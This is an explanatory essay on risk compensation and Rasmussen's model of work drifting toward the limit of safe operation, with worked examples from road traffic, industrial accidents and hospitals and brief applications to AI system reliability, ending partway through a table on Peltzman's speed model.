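# Drift toward the limits of safe operation when systems become more reliable

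## What would it mean for a gain in safety to be used up?

When engineers make a machine more reliable, the people who run it can keep the added safety or use it up, for example by running the machine faster, using it more or checking it less. Most research on this choice concerns road traffic, where writers were already arguing about it in the 1930s. Later work examined it in factories and shipping, and it now arises with AI systems too.

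A driver can use up the safety gained from better brakes by driving faster. Leaving aside the driver's reaction time, a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour needs about 52 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. With brakes that slow it by 7.5 metres per second every second, it needs about 42 metres. A driver who stays at 90 gains ten metres of spare road. One who speeds up to 100 is back at roughly the old stopping distance but saves time, and one who settles at 95 gets some of each benefit. The driver at 100 is in one respect worse off than before the improvement, because a crash at full speed would involve nearly a quarter more energy. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed.

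Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, opens with a passage from the late 1930s arguing that better brakes alone make driving no safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping distance and leaves the same relative margin as before. He then quotes a 1949 reply by Smeed, who accepted that there would nearly always be a tendency of this kind but saw no reason why it should always bring accidents back to exactly the old number. They disagree about how much of the safety gain drivers use up, and settling that takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

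### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how often a system does its job, per task or per hour of use. The standard engineering definition, quoted in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025), specifies the conditions and the period, so a pump's excellent record in clean water doesn't show that it is reliable in seawater. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the job goes wrong although no single component appears to have failed. On the same account, a system behaves reliably if it detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person.

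Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it depends on how people use a system as well as on the system's reliability. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, gives the example of a gun in a column in Communications of the ACM. A reliable gun is safe when someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, but firing it the same way in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe, even though the gun is just as reliable. She also cites the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

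Harm can also come from the way sound parts interact. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this old finding of accident research to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that good benchmark scores, which describe a component, are necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish that the whole system of software, staff and procedures is safe. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), reliability was a better guide to safety when most accidents started with a broken part. A system with an unreliable component can still be safe if something else stops the component's errors before they hurt anyone.

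Three more terms describe how people run a system:

- Margin is the distance between the way people normally run a system and the point where they lose control of it. It includes checks, spare time and backups.
- Tempo is how fast and how often people use the system.
- Exposure is the number of tasks, hours, people or assets that a failure could touch.

The ten spare metres of road are the margin, the driver's speed is the tempo, and the exposure includes the trips the driver makes and everyone in or near the car. Better brakes by themselves only add to the margin, and the extra margin lasts until the driver uses it.

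### Counting the harm

A simple formula keeps these things apart:

*Expected harm = tasks × failure rate per task × share of failures not caught × loss per failure*

Only the failure rate measures reliability. The people in charge choose the number of tasks, and their checks largely determine how many failures get through. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that when a person works alongside AI, the joint system fails only if both miss the same hazard. These checks are also why the same failure rate can be tolerable in one setting and intolerable in another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as code or a booking system. It argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because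 a person reviews its output before anything happens, but would be unacceptable if nobody reviewed it.

The last factor, loss per failure, needs care because it is an average. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score similarly, multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity when it does. They exclude that score from their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% would still score well on that average.

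Leveson has a more basic objection to this sort of arithmetic. In forty years of reading accident reports, she writes, she found that for virtually every accident, somebody had calculated that it could not or would not happen. Those calculations multiplied the failure rates of components, usually as if the failures were independent, and left out accidents in which every component worked. This is a strong objection to using such a formula to predict accidents. It is a weaker objection to using one to track how much of a safety gain has been used up, provided that "failure" means a task that went wrong for any reason, including a harmful interaction between parts that each worked properly.

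In an invented example, an office runs 1,000 tasks a month through a system that fails on 2% of them, or 20 tasks. Checks catch 80% of these failures, so 4 get through. A new version fails a tenth as often. If the office changes nothing else, there are 2 failures a month and 0.4 get through, on average. But suppose the office likes the new version, gives it more to do and lightens the checks.

| | Tasks a month | Failure rate | Failures caught | Uncaught failures a month | Uncaught failures per task | Offset share |
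|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 4 | 0.4% | – |
| New version, same use | 1,000 | 0.2% | 80% | 0.4 | 0.04% | 0% |
| New version, twice the tasks | 2,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 2 | 0.1% | 44% |
| New version, five times the tasks | 5,000 | 0.2% | 20% | 8 | 0.16% | 211% |

The last column shows the offset share, which is the part of the expected safety gain that changed use takes away:

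*Offset share = (actual harm − harm expected with unchanged use) ÷ (old harm − harm expected with unchanged use)*

The office could have expected uncaught failures to fall from 4 a month to 0.4, a reduction of 3.6. (Each failure causes the same loss here, so counting failures is as good as counting losses.) At 2,000 tasks it has 2, which is 1.6 more than expected, so the offset share is 1.6 divided by 3.6, or 44%. At 5,000 tasks it has 8, twice as many as it had with the worse software. That is 7.6 more than expected, so the offset share is 211%.

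An office can easily use up a gain in safety without making any single reckless decision. The new version is ten times as reliable, so the office breaks even when the other factors together have grown tenfold. It now runs five times as many tasks, which leaves room for only a doubling elsewhere. But the checks now miss 80% of failures instead of 20%, a fourfold increase, so the other factors have grown twentyfold in total. If the checks still caught 60% of failures, the office would be back at exactly the original figure of 4.

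"Unchanged use" depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the same checks still catch 80% of failures, as in the example. If the new version has eliminated the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to spot, and the catch rate could drop even if nobody has relaxed. The second is that use would not have grown without the improvement. An office whose business was already expanding would have run more tasks with the old version too, so it would be wrong to attribute all the harm from the extra tasks to the improvement. In that case, it is fairer to compare with the use that would have occurred without the better system. Nobody can observe that directly, which is one reason estimates of real offsets differ so much.

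### Which harm?

In the last row of the table, uncaught failures per task have fallen from 0.4% to 0.16%. A customer with one task to submit is better off than before, but the office has twice as many total failures to clean up. With the per-task figures, the offset formula gives a share of 33% instead of 211%, so by that measure the office has kept two thirds of its gain.

Road deaths also show that a rate can fall sharply while the total stays large. *Measures to improve traffic safety* (Evans, 2004) reports that deaths per distance travelled in the United States fell by 94% between 1921 and 2002, yet the country still had more than 40,000 road deaths a year at the end of that period. It also calculates that one driver died for every 172 million kilometres of driving, a distance that would take someone who drives 25,000 kilometres a year about 7,000 years to cover. Drivers who judge the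 risk by personal experience therefore have little reason to be cautious. These figures do not show, however, that Americans drove more because driving had become safer.

The harm can also be compared with the benefit people got from the extra use. If each of the office's original 1,000 tasks was worth 10 units of value and each of the 4,000 new ones is worth the same, uncaught failures per 10,000 units of value fall from 4 to 1.6. But people tend to put a tool to its best uses first, so the new tasks may be worth less. If they are worth only 1 unit each, total value rises from 10,000 to 14,000 units and failures per 10,000 units rise from 4 to 5.7, even though failures per task are the same as in the first case.

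Someone who judges by benefit may well conclude that the office made a sensible trade if an uncaught failure means an awkward email and the extra work pays well. The same trade looks much worse if each failure can injure somebody. It also matters whether the people who benefit are the ones who bear the risk. A driver who uses better brakes to drive faster gets all of the saved time, while pedestrians bear some of the risk.

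Whether a safety gain has been used up also depends on how we measure harm. Evans (1991) describes a Munich study that randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking. Both groups had about the same number of crashes, so by that measure the drivers had offset the whole gain. But the crashes that the brakes seemed to have induced were less severe than those they had prevented, and Evans concludes that the brakes did reduce harm, though by less than engineers would have expected.

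### Partial, full and more than full

The claim that people use up some of a safety gain is modest, and Evans thinks it is beyond reasonable dispute for road traffic. He writes the actual change in safety as (1 + *f*) times the change engineers expected, where *f* represents users' reaction. The share of the expected gain that is offset is −*f*, so an *f* of −0.44 means an offset of 44%.

A partial offset is any offset between 0% and 100%. In a 1976 experiment by Evans and Herman, drivers waited at a crossing and judged the last moment at which they would still pull out in front of an oncoming car. When the experimenters gave the waiting car stronger acceleration, which added half a second of margin, the drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They used up about three quarters of the gain and kept the rest. Since nobody crashed, this is an offset of margin rather than of harm, and keeping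 a quarter of the added margin need not mean getting a quarter of the possible reduction in crashes.

Full offset (100%) is a much stronger claim, because something would have to bring harm back to its old level and hold it there. It is also very hard to prove because, as Evans points out, a study can never show that a measure had no effect, only that any effect was too small for the study to detect.

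An offset of more than 100% leaves people less safe than they were before the improvement. Evans's clearest example is a comparison of 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Relative to the number of people crossing, drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians at the painted ones. Evans attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel more secure without making drivers more careful. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes another way a safety improvement can backfire. If people use up an added margin, safety depends on how well they can recover once something goes wrong, so a redesign that makes the loss of control more sudden can leave the system more dangerous than it was. The offset can also be negative, meaning that people become more careful after the improvement. Wearing a seat belt might remind people that crashes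 happen, and Evans thinks belt laws are, if anything, more likely to have made drivers careful than careless.

These percentages don't show why people changed their behaviour. Evans objects to the term "risk compensation" because it builds an explanation into the name of the thing that needs explaining. The term is too common to avoid, but here it means only riskier behaviour in response to added protection, whatever the motive and however large the effect. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of distance-keeping during the Covid-19 pandemic, similarly distinguishes risk compensation, which concerns behaviour and its effect on the real probability of harm, from risk homeostasis, a supposed psychological drive to keep perceived risk at a preferred level. A large offset therefore doesn't prove that such a drive exists.

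Lave and Weber first suggested in 1970 that people offset safety measures, according to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006). *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) tested the idea on American car-safety rules. *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (Wilde, 1982) went further and proposed that the accident rate ultimately depends on the level of risk a population accepts. In 1997 Rasmussen argued that pressure to save money and effort moves everyday work in organisations toward the limit of safe operation.

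## Why does work move toward the limit of safe operation?

Rasmussen studied industrial risk for several decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where he began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. He and his colleagues often found that when they tried to make one part of a system safer, the people working in it adapted in unpredicted ways that offset the improvement. His 1997 paper gives a general explanation that doesn't require anyone to be careless.

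Rasmussen starts from the fact that instructions never settle every detail of a job. Workers who meet all their targets still choose how and when to do each part of the work, and whoever wrote the instructions couldn't foresee what else would need doing at the same time. As a result, people practically never follow rules to the letter. Civil servants can even strike by following the rules exactly. Researchers have repeatedly found that operators modify their instructions even in nuclear power stations, where procedures leave little freedom. Rasmussen considers these changes quite rational, given the operators' workload and limited time.

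### Three boundaries and two pressures

In his diagram, the possible ways of doing a job form an area with three edges. Beyond one edge, the work costs more than the organisation can afford, and beyond another, it demands more effort than the staff will accept. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, where people may lose control of the process. An accident can follow if they cross it and cannot get back.

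Current practice lies inside this area. Managers push it away from economic failure by asking for more output at lower cost, while staff push it away from overwork by looking for easier ways to do the same job. Together they push it closer to an accident, though neither group wants that.

Work moves toward the limit irregularly, through small changes in how people do it. When a colleague is ill or a part arrives late, for example, people do things slightly differently that day. Rasmussen compares these local variations to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. By themselves they would take the work in no particular direction, but people notice which variations save effort, and managers encourage the ones that save money.

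Suppose a crew does a weekly inspection that takes 60 minutes. Each week somebody tries a change that is equally likely to add or save two minutes. If the crew kept every change, the inspection would still take 60 minutes on average after a year. Now suppose it keeps all the changes that save time but only half of those that add time. The inspection gets shorter by half a minute a week on average, and after a year it takes about 34 minutes. If a proper inspection needs at least 40 minutes, the average crew reaches that limit after 40 weeks, without ever cutting more than two minutes at once.

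The crew may not know that 40 minutes is the limit. The diagram has a second line, inside the boundary of acceptable performance, that shows where people think the limit is. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a blog post about the model, explains that this line is there because nobody knows exactly where the real boundary is. Rasmussen calls the space between the two lines the error margin.

Safety campaigns can push work back from the limit. If a campaign persuaded the inspection crew to keep every change that added time, the average would stop falling. It would start falling again once the crew lost interest, because they would still have the same reasons to save time. This is why Rasmussen thinks the struggle for a good "safety culture" never ends. It works only while it continues to counteract the pressures of the job.

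### Why backups decay

Designers of hazardous plants add several layers of protection so that no single failure can cause a disaster, a strategy called defence in depth. Rasmussen argues that these layers tend to decay when the pressure to cut costs dominates. If one layer backs up another, breaking one of them has no immediate, visible effect, so someone who skips a check sees the same result as when they did it.

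Some made-up numbers show how misleading this can be. A storage tank fills too far ten times a year. Operators respond to an alarm, and if that fails, an automatic valve shuts off the flow. Each protection fails independently one time in 100, so the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. Then the operators start ignoring the alarm because the valve always seems to work. Meanwhile, the maintenance department tests the valve less often to save money, and the valve now fails one time in ten.

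| Average time between overflows | Valve tested on schedule | Valve tested less often |
|---|---|---|
| Operators respond to the alarm | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| Operators ignore the alarm | 10 years | 1 year |

The maintenance department might reasonably accept one overflow a century, but that figure is right only if the operators still respond to the alarm. If they don't, the same decision leads to an overflow every year. Rasmussen argues that the limit of safe behaviour for one person depends on which defences other people have already broken. People won't discover the problem quickly from experience, because operators who ignore the alarm while the valve is still in good order have about a 60% chance of going five years without an overflow.

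Rasmussen argues that the conditions for an accident are already in place before it happens, so a quite normal variation in somebody's behaviour can set it off. If an extra safety measure had prevented that particular trigger, he argues, another would probably have come along later. He cites court reports on the chemical plant accidents at Flixborough and Bhopal, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. In his reading, the organisations had moved systematically toward an accident as they tried to cut costs in a competitive environment, and none of the accidents was a coincidence of independent failures.

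The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Rasmussen's diagram of the causes covers the design of the vessel and the harbours, the management of cargo and passengers, traffic scheduling, and the operation of the ship. Some of the causes made the ship less stable: the shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and there were too many passengers. Others affected how the crew docked the ship. The company had transferred the Herald to Zeebrugge, the docking procedure had changed, operations managers were applying time pressure, and the crew was using unsafe rules of thumb.

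Rasmussen describes the people who made these decisions as each trying to save costs in their own part of the business. They worked in different departments and organisations, at different times, and couldn't easily see the state of the other defences. Nobody making these everyday decisions could see the whole combination, which an investigator can lay out afterwards.

Rasmussen concludes from investigations of supertanker and ferry accidents that the depressed shipping market of the 1980s led to competition that neutralised the insurers and national administrations overseeing shipowners. Shipowners also influenced the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships. If this is right, a depressed market can weaken outside checks just when companies have most reason to cut corners.

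### When a wider margin makes things worse

If designers change a system so that people lose control less easily, Rasmussen expects that people's natural adaptation will very probably offset the improvement. He mentions radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. The redesign can then reduce safety if it narrows what he calls the recovery zone, where things have begun to go wrong but people can still regain control.

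Imagine a driver who takes the same bend every day. His old tyres start to slide at 80 kilometres an hour, but he can correct the slide at speeds up to 90. He buys new tyres that start to slide at 100 and lose all grip at 102. He likes to stay 5 kilometres an hour below the speed at which the tyres start to slide, so he used to take the bend at 75 and now takes it at 95.

With the old tyres, he could misjudge his speed by 15 kilometres an hour before losing control, but with the new ones he can misjudge it by only 7. If he had stayed at 75, the new tyres would have given him a margin of 27. They added 12 kilometres an hour to his margin, but he used up 20 by driving faster, an offset share of 167%. His margin shrank both because he drove faster and because the new tyres lose their grip more suddenly. If they lost it as gradually as the old ones, so that he could still correct a slide at up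 to 110, his margin would still be 15.

This driver goes by how the car feels and never estimates his chance of crashing. Rasmussen thinks people generally stay close to the edge of control this way, by sensing how a car or machine responds to them rather than by tracking an abstract variable called risk. Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis says instead that people aim for a particular level of risk. Rasmussen cites the traffic researcher Taylor, who observed that drivers try to keep their arousal constant and speed up when conditions become too undemanding.

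If Rasmussen is right, people should use up the added safety from improvements that change how a task feels, such as better grip, much more readily than the added safety from ones they never notice, such as a stronger car roof. The amount of safety added would matter less than whether people can feel the improvement in normal use.

According to *Transgressing the boundaries*, Rasmussen thinks that pressure to be faster and cheaper pushes a system toward the safety boundary, while the safety researcher David Woods thinks it makes the system brittle, so that it performs badly near its limits. Both could be true, which would be worse than either alone, because the same cost-cutting would bring work closer to the limit and narrow the recovery zone.

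### Hospitals without a spare bed

*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applied the model to hospitals that had run out of spare capacity. The title is slang from nuclear power. A steam boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water, but if it fills completely with water, it "goes solid" and suddenly becomes hard to control.

In the past, events in one part of a hospital had limited effects elsewhere. If intensive care was full, the recovery room could look after a patient for a while. Cook and Rasmussen argue that modern management techniques and information systems made hospitals more efficient but removed the spare capacity that had absorbed surges in demand. When every unit is full, a small delay in one place can hold up work everywhere else.

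In one of their cases, from a large American hospital, a nurse called the recovery room near the end of a routine operation to say that a patient was on the way, but the recovery room was full. One of the patients there should have gone straight to intensive care, but a patient who was well enough for an ordinary ward was in that bed. The ward bed was occupied by a man who was ready to go home, and his wait for a relative to collect him was holding up the operating theatre.

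The hospital remained in this state for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators paired each new surgical patient with somebody they expected to discharge, and senior managers got involved in moment-to-moment decisions about beds. In another case, staff had to cancel an operation when the patient was already under anaesthetic. They had been counting on an intensive care bed, but the patient due to leave it had got worse. It had become routine to start operations expecting a bed to become available.

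Cook and Rasmussen use a refined version of the 1997 model to explain how such habits form. An organisation develops its own idea of how close to an accident it may safely operate, which they call the marginal boundary. People sometimes cross this boundary, deliberately or by mistake, usually without harm. The organisation may then move the boundary outward, until work that would once have caused alarm becomes normal. It usually moves the boundary back in after a painful and well-publicised accident, but the boundary can creep outward again during long periods without one.

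In this version, the size of each change in how an organisation works matters as well as its distance from the limit. An organisation can operate fairly close to the limit if these changes are small, because it is unlikely to cross the limit by accident. Going solid makes the changes bigger. It also tends to happen to hospitals already near the limit, where one delayed discharge can be enough to push them over it.

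Hospitals have financial reasons to stay full, since they can spread their fixed costs over more patients. Staff find ways to protect themselves. They may exaggerate how ill their patients are to get more nurses, say that a free bed is still being cleaned, or keep a patient in intensive care longer than necessary to save the bed for another patient's operation. These tricks help one unit but prolong the shortage for the whole hospital.

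Cook and Rasmussen apply the same reasoning to improvements. They warn that if hospital information technology moves the accident boundary further away, as its enthusiasts expect, the marginal boundary may creep outward too and offset the gain. They also warn that the technology ties units more closely together, which allows bigger swings. They quote a "law of stretched systems", which they credit to Hirschhorn: "As soon as there is some improvement, some new technology, we stretch it". They don't measure how much any hospital stretched a new system or how many patients suffered as a result, and they acknowledge that there are few research results in the area.

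### Testing the model

Researchers have used computer simulations to check whether the argument is internally consistent. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* (2017) describes a system dynamics model, which simulates how quantities affect one another over time through feedback. In the model, pressure to improve performance makes an organisation's boundary of acceptable performance drift, which can put the organisation at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. The simulation reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen described across a variety of scenarios. Lyneis and Madnick's simulation in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety* (2009) instead combined research on the organisational factors that predict safety with the theory that organisations must learn from their mistakes.

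A simulation of this kind can show that the forces in Rasmussen's model are enough to produce drift, but we need evidence from workplaces to tell whether real organisations behave like the equations. The evidence in the 1997 paper comes mostly from accidents.

Relying on accident investigations is a serious weakness, because an investigator who works backwards from a wreck will almost certainly find shortcuts and broken rules. Rasmussen says that people practically never follow rules to the letter, so the investigator would presumably have found plenty of shortcuts on ferries that arrived safely too. He reasonably uses this observation to argue against blaming accidents on whoever last broke a rule, but it also makes shortcuts before an accident poor evidence of drift. To find out whether the compromises behind the Zeebrugge disaster were unusual, we would have to look for them on similar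 ferries that never capsized. The paper doesn't make that comparison, and it gives cases but no rates.

Drift also happens over time. The Zeebrugge diagram shows a few changes, such as the added equipment and the transfer of the ship, but it mostly lists conditions that contributed to the accident. Some of them may have been just as bad ten years earlier. Without a record of how the margin changed, we can't distinguish a company that slowly became unsafe from one that had always been unsafe and had avoided an accident by luck.

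*fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, a polemical blog post, makes a similar complaint about a study of the 2010 Pike River coal mine disaster. It accuses the study of accepting without question the idea of drift into failure, which it attributes to the safety writer Dekker, and then making the event fit. The post doesn't test the idea either. Yet the idea is still accepted without such tests. For example, *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) presents the drift toward the boundary as a natural tendency that Rasmussen observed.

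The boundary of safe operation is usually invisible, and Cook and Rasmussen concede that only accidents show unambiguously where it is. This makes it dangerously easy to fit the model to any outcome. If there is an accident, one can say that work drifted too far, and if there isn't, that the organisation still has some margin left or a strong safety culture.

This problem is worse for some hazards than others, and Rasmussen distinguishes three situations. Ordinary workplace injuries are frequent enough that safety managers can count them to see whether safety is improving. Hotel fires, train collisions and plane crashes are rarer, and designers improve their defences after analysing the latest major accident. Nuclear accidents would be too harmful to learn from in this way, so engineers calculate in advance the conditions under which a plant is safe, and staff can then monitor whether it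 still meets them. Researchers could therefore look for drift in such a plant before anything went wrong, although the calculated limit might be mistaken. Rasmussen says that finding the boundary for less structured kinds of work still requires research.

Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tried to measure drift in running software. He notes that Rasmussen's original diagram doesn't specify what to measure, in what units, or where the boundaries are. His main example is retries. When one program's request to another fails, the first program can try again, which may rescue the request but also creates extra work. In his tests, 667 requests succeeded only on the third attempt, so allowing a second retry had an obvious local benefit. An engineer who looked only at those successes could easily miss the growing load.

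Krasnovsky's monitor records what share of all attempts are retries and whether that share is moving toward a set limit. In two of the test runs the share was 16.67%, well under the limit of 50%, but it had risen to that level in the first and fallen to it in the second. A single reading could not have shown that the first run was moving toward the limit and the second away from it.

Accident investigations usually lack this kind of record. But each run lasted only about three minutes and used scripted faults, and Krasnovsky hasn't yet shown that crossing the retry limits leads to a service failure. His monitor can detect movement toward a limit, but it doesn't measure the pressures on the engineers, so he hasn't shown that cost and effort cause that movement.

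Lando, Henriqson and Rodrigues worry in *Ethical outcomes in research* that safety indicators may push organisations closer to the boundary of safe operation, because researchers design the indicators to show how far a system can go at an acceptable risk. Rasmussen's model would predict this if managers treated the measured distance to the boundary as spare capacity. That possibility complicates his recommendation to make boundaries visible as a remedy for drift.

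Defenders of the model can reply that it was meant to help people act before an accident. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) argues that when technology and markets change quickly, organisations can no longer rely on lessons from past accidents and should instead measure their current level of safety against an explicit target. On this view, the lack of rates in the 1997 paper is a reason to start measuring. Defenders can add that Rasmussen called migration very likely under strong pressure, not inevitable, and that a fall in accidents doesn't refute him. American roads became far safer per kilometre during the twentieth century, but engineers may have moved the boundary outward faster than drivers moved toward it.

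These are fair replies, but each makes the model harder to disprove. To test it convincingly, researchers would have to choose comparable organisations before any had an accident and follow their margins for several years. In hospitals, for example, they could record the number of spare beds and how often surgeons start operating without a confirmed place for the patient afterwards. If margins shrank no faster in the hospitals under the greatest pressure to save money and effort, that would count strongly against the model. The researchers would also need a separate measure of efforts to protect safety. Otherwise, a defender of the model could attribute every stable margin to a good safety culture.

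Researchers could also test Rasmussen's model by studying what happens after an improvement. The model predicts that if a hospital gains spare capacity that its managers could profitably use, and no rule or campaign protects it, they will rarely leave it unused for years. Finding that this was common would count against the model. Rasmussen's claim that the feel of control guides people could be wrong even if they do move toward the limit. It would be wrong if people used up protection they couldn't feel just as readily as protection they could.

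## Do people aim at a fixed level of risk?

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Ontario, argued that people do aim at a fixed level of risk. In the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), he imagines a new cigarette that causes half as many deaths as an ordinary one but is otherwise identical. If concern for their health alone limits how much people smoke, smokers will smoke twice as much and run the same risk as before. Fewer smokers will quit and more people will start, so deaths from smoking will rise. But Wilde doesn't expect total deaths to rise, because he argues that people accept only so much danger to their health and so will cut down on other risky habits that they enjoy less.

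### A thermostat for risk

Wilde calls the level of risk that people accept their target risk. His theory of road accidents describes a loop:

1. Drivers perceive a certain risk of having an accident.
2. They compare it with their target risk.
3. If driving seems safer than their target, they drive faster, less carefully or more often. If it seems more dangerous, they take more care.
4. Everybody's actions over a year add up to that year's accident rate.
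5. After a delay, the accident rate affects how dangerous driving seems, and drivers adjust again.

Wilde compares this with a thermostat. A slow heating system or an insensitive thermometer makes the temperature in a house swing more widely, but the average stays at the setting. Drivers may misjudge a new safety measure, so that accidents fall for a while, but he expects the rate to return to its old level once they learn how safe the roads have become. The average changes permanently only if people choose a new target or consistently misjudge the risk. For example, drivers who always thought a road more dangerous than it was would remain safer on it than they meant to be.

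His best-known example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. The research review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that traffic deaths and injuries per head fell sharply, then returned to their previous levels within a year. Wilde argues that drivers were very careful until they learned they had overestimated the danger. This is good evidence that people respond to the risk they perceive. But neither side of the road is inherently safer, so most theories would predict a return to the old rate once drivers were used to the change. The episode doesn't show that people would cancel out a lasting safety improvement.

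According to Wilde, people's target level of risk depends on the benefits and drawbacks they expect from risky behaviour and from safe behaviour. A courier who is paid by the parcel can earn more by speeding, but he risks a fine or a crash. If he drives slowly, he makes fewer deliveries but may earn a bonus for a year without accidents. His employer could lower his target risk by raising the bonus or no longer paying by the parcel.

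Since Wilde thinks the accident rate ultimately depends on target risk alone, he expects no lasting gain from better brakes or driver training, which make it possible to be safer without making people want to be. He therefore favours rewards for safety. In the ILO Encyclopaedia he cites a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace programmes, which found that incentives and recognition were generally more effective than engineering improvements. The only side effect he reports is that employees may hide minor accidents to protect their reward. However, the success of rewards is weak evidence that people adjust their behaviour to maintain a target level of risk, because anyone who weighs benefits against drawbacks would take more care if an accident meant losing a bonus.

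### Per hour, per head or per kilometre

Wilde doesn't claim that accidents per kilometre stay constant. Jackson (1991), in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, gives his formula:

*Total accident loss = average target risk × average hours of exposure × population*

The target risk here is a rate per hour. Imagine a region with 100,000 drivers who each drive 300 hours a year and accept one accident per 10,000 hours. They have 3,000 accidents a year. The region then builds motorways that let them travel at 80 kilometres an hour instead of 40. If they still drive 300 hours a year and accept the same risk per hour, they have one accident every 800,000 kilometres instead of every 400,000, but still 3,000 accidents a year, because they drive twice as far. An engineer might call the motorways a success because the accident rate per kilometre has halved, whereas Wilde would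 say that people had used the whole safety gain to travel further.

Wilde also expects the annual accident rate per head to stay constant. This follows from a constant risk per hour only if people's hours on the road stay the same. If the new motorways led drivers to spend 360 hours a year on the road, the region would have 3,600 accidents even though nobody accepted a higher risk per hour.

American records give more support to the prediction about deaths per head. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, quote Wilde's observation that traffic deaths per head showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, while deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine. They worked for an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, and they reply that deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% afterwards. If there was no trend over the sixty years,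 the rate must have risen before it fell. Wilde's long period hides that fall, but O'Neill and Williams start their count in the year of a major American car-safety law. A flat rate could also occur without people aiming at a fixed level of risk, because more people were driving longer distances, which pushed deaths up, while each kilometre was becoming safer.

The prediction per hour fits much worse because American deaths per kilometre fell so far during the twentieth century. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans puts the 1921 rate at over ten times that of 1988, so average speeds would have had to rise more than tenfold to keep deaths per hour the same. Evans also argues that no reasonable conversion to injury crashes or damage-only crashes per hour could eliminate such a large difference. This addresses the possible objection that minor crashes replaced fatal ones,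 since Wilde's accident loss includes injuries and damage as well as deaths.

Some critics of risk homoeostasis theory use the wrong rate. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless, 2002) contains arguments for and against the theory. In the case against it, the evidence presented as the most compelling is a fall of nearly two thirds in American car-occupant deaths per unit of distance between 1964 and 1990. Wilde's theory allows deaths per kilometre to fall. This fall counts against it only because average speeds would have had to nearly triple to keep deaths per hour of travel constant.

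### Trading speed against loss

The economist Sam Peltzman explained why people offset safety measures, without assuming that they aim at a fixed level of risk. *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) summarises his model. A driver with a given distance to cover decides how much time to spend on the journey and how much to spend on precautions. Driving faster saves time but makes an accident more likely, while precautions reduce the loss if one happens. When a regulator makes cars safer, the driver loses less in an accident and so gains by driving faster.

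Vrolix compares this to a fall in price. Drivers accept a higher chance of death in exchange for speed and thrills, and safety equipment lowers that chance at the same speed. They then drive faster, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls, but the model doesn't determine how much faster. Wilde predicts that they will speed up enough to return to the old level of risk.

How much of the gain a driver uses up depends on how quickly the benefit of going faster runs out. The following illustration applies Peltzman's reasoning, but the formulas aren't his. A driver who travels at speed *s* has an accident with probability *k·sⁿ*, where *k* describes how dangerous the car and road are and *n* how steeply the risk rises with speed. Travelling at that speed is worth *b(s)* to the driver, and an accident costs *L*. The driver chooses the speed that gives the highest net benefit:

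*Net benefit = b(s) − k·sⁿ·L*

At that speed, going very slightly faster would add exactly as much expected loss as benefit:

*b′(s) = n·k·sⁿ⁻¹·L*

Here *b′(s)* is the marginal benefit, meaning the extra benefit from a small increase in speed. Multiplying both sides by *s* turns the right-hand side into *n·L* times the accident probability, so:

*Accident probability at the chosen speed = s·b′(s) ÷ (n·L)*

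The danger of the road, *k*, no longer appears in the formula. It matters only because it affects the speed the driver chooses. Suppose *n* is 2 and an engineer halves *k*. If nobody drove faster, the accident probability would fall by 50%.

| Benefit of speed | Chosen speed | Accident probability | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to speed | Doubles | Doubles | 300% |
| Logarithmic (each doubling of speed is worth the same) | Rises by 41% | Stays the same | 100% |
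| Marginal benefit falls as 1/*s*² | Rises by 26% | Falls by about 21% | About 59% |

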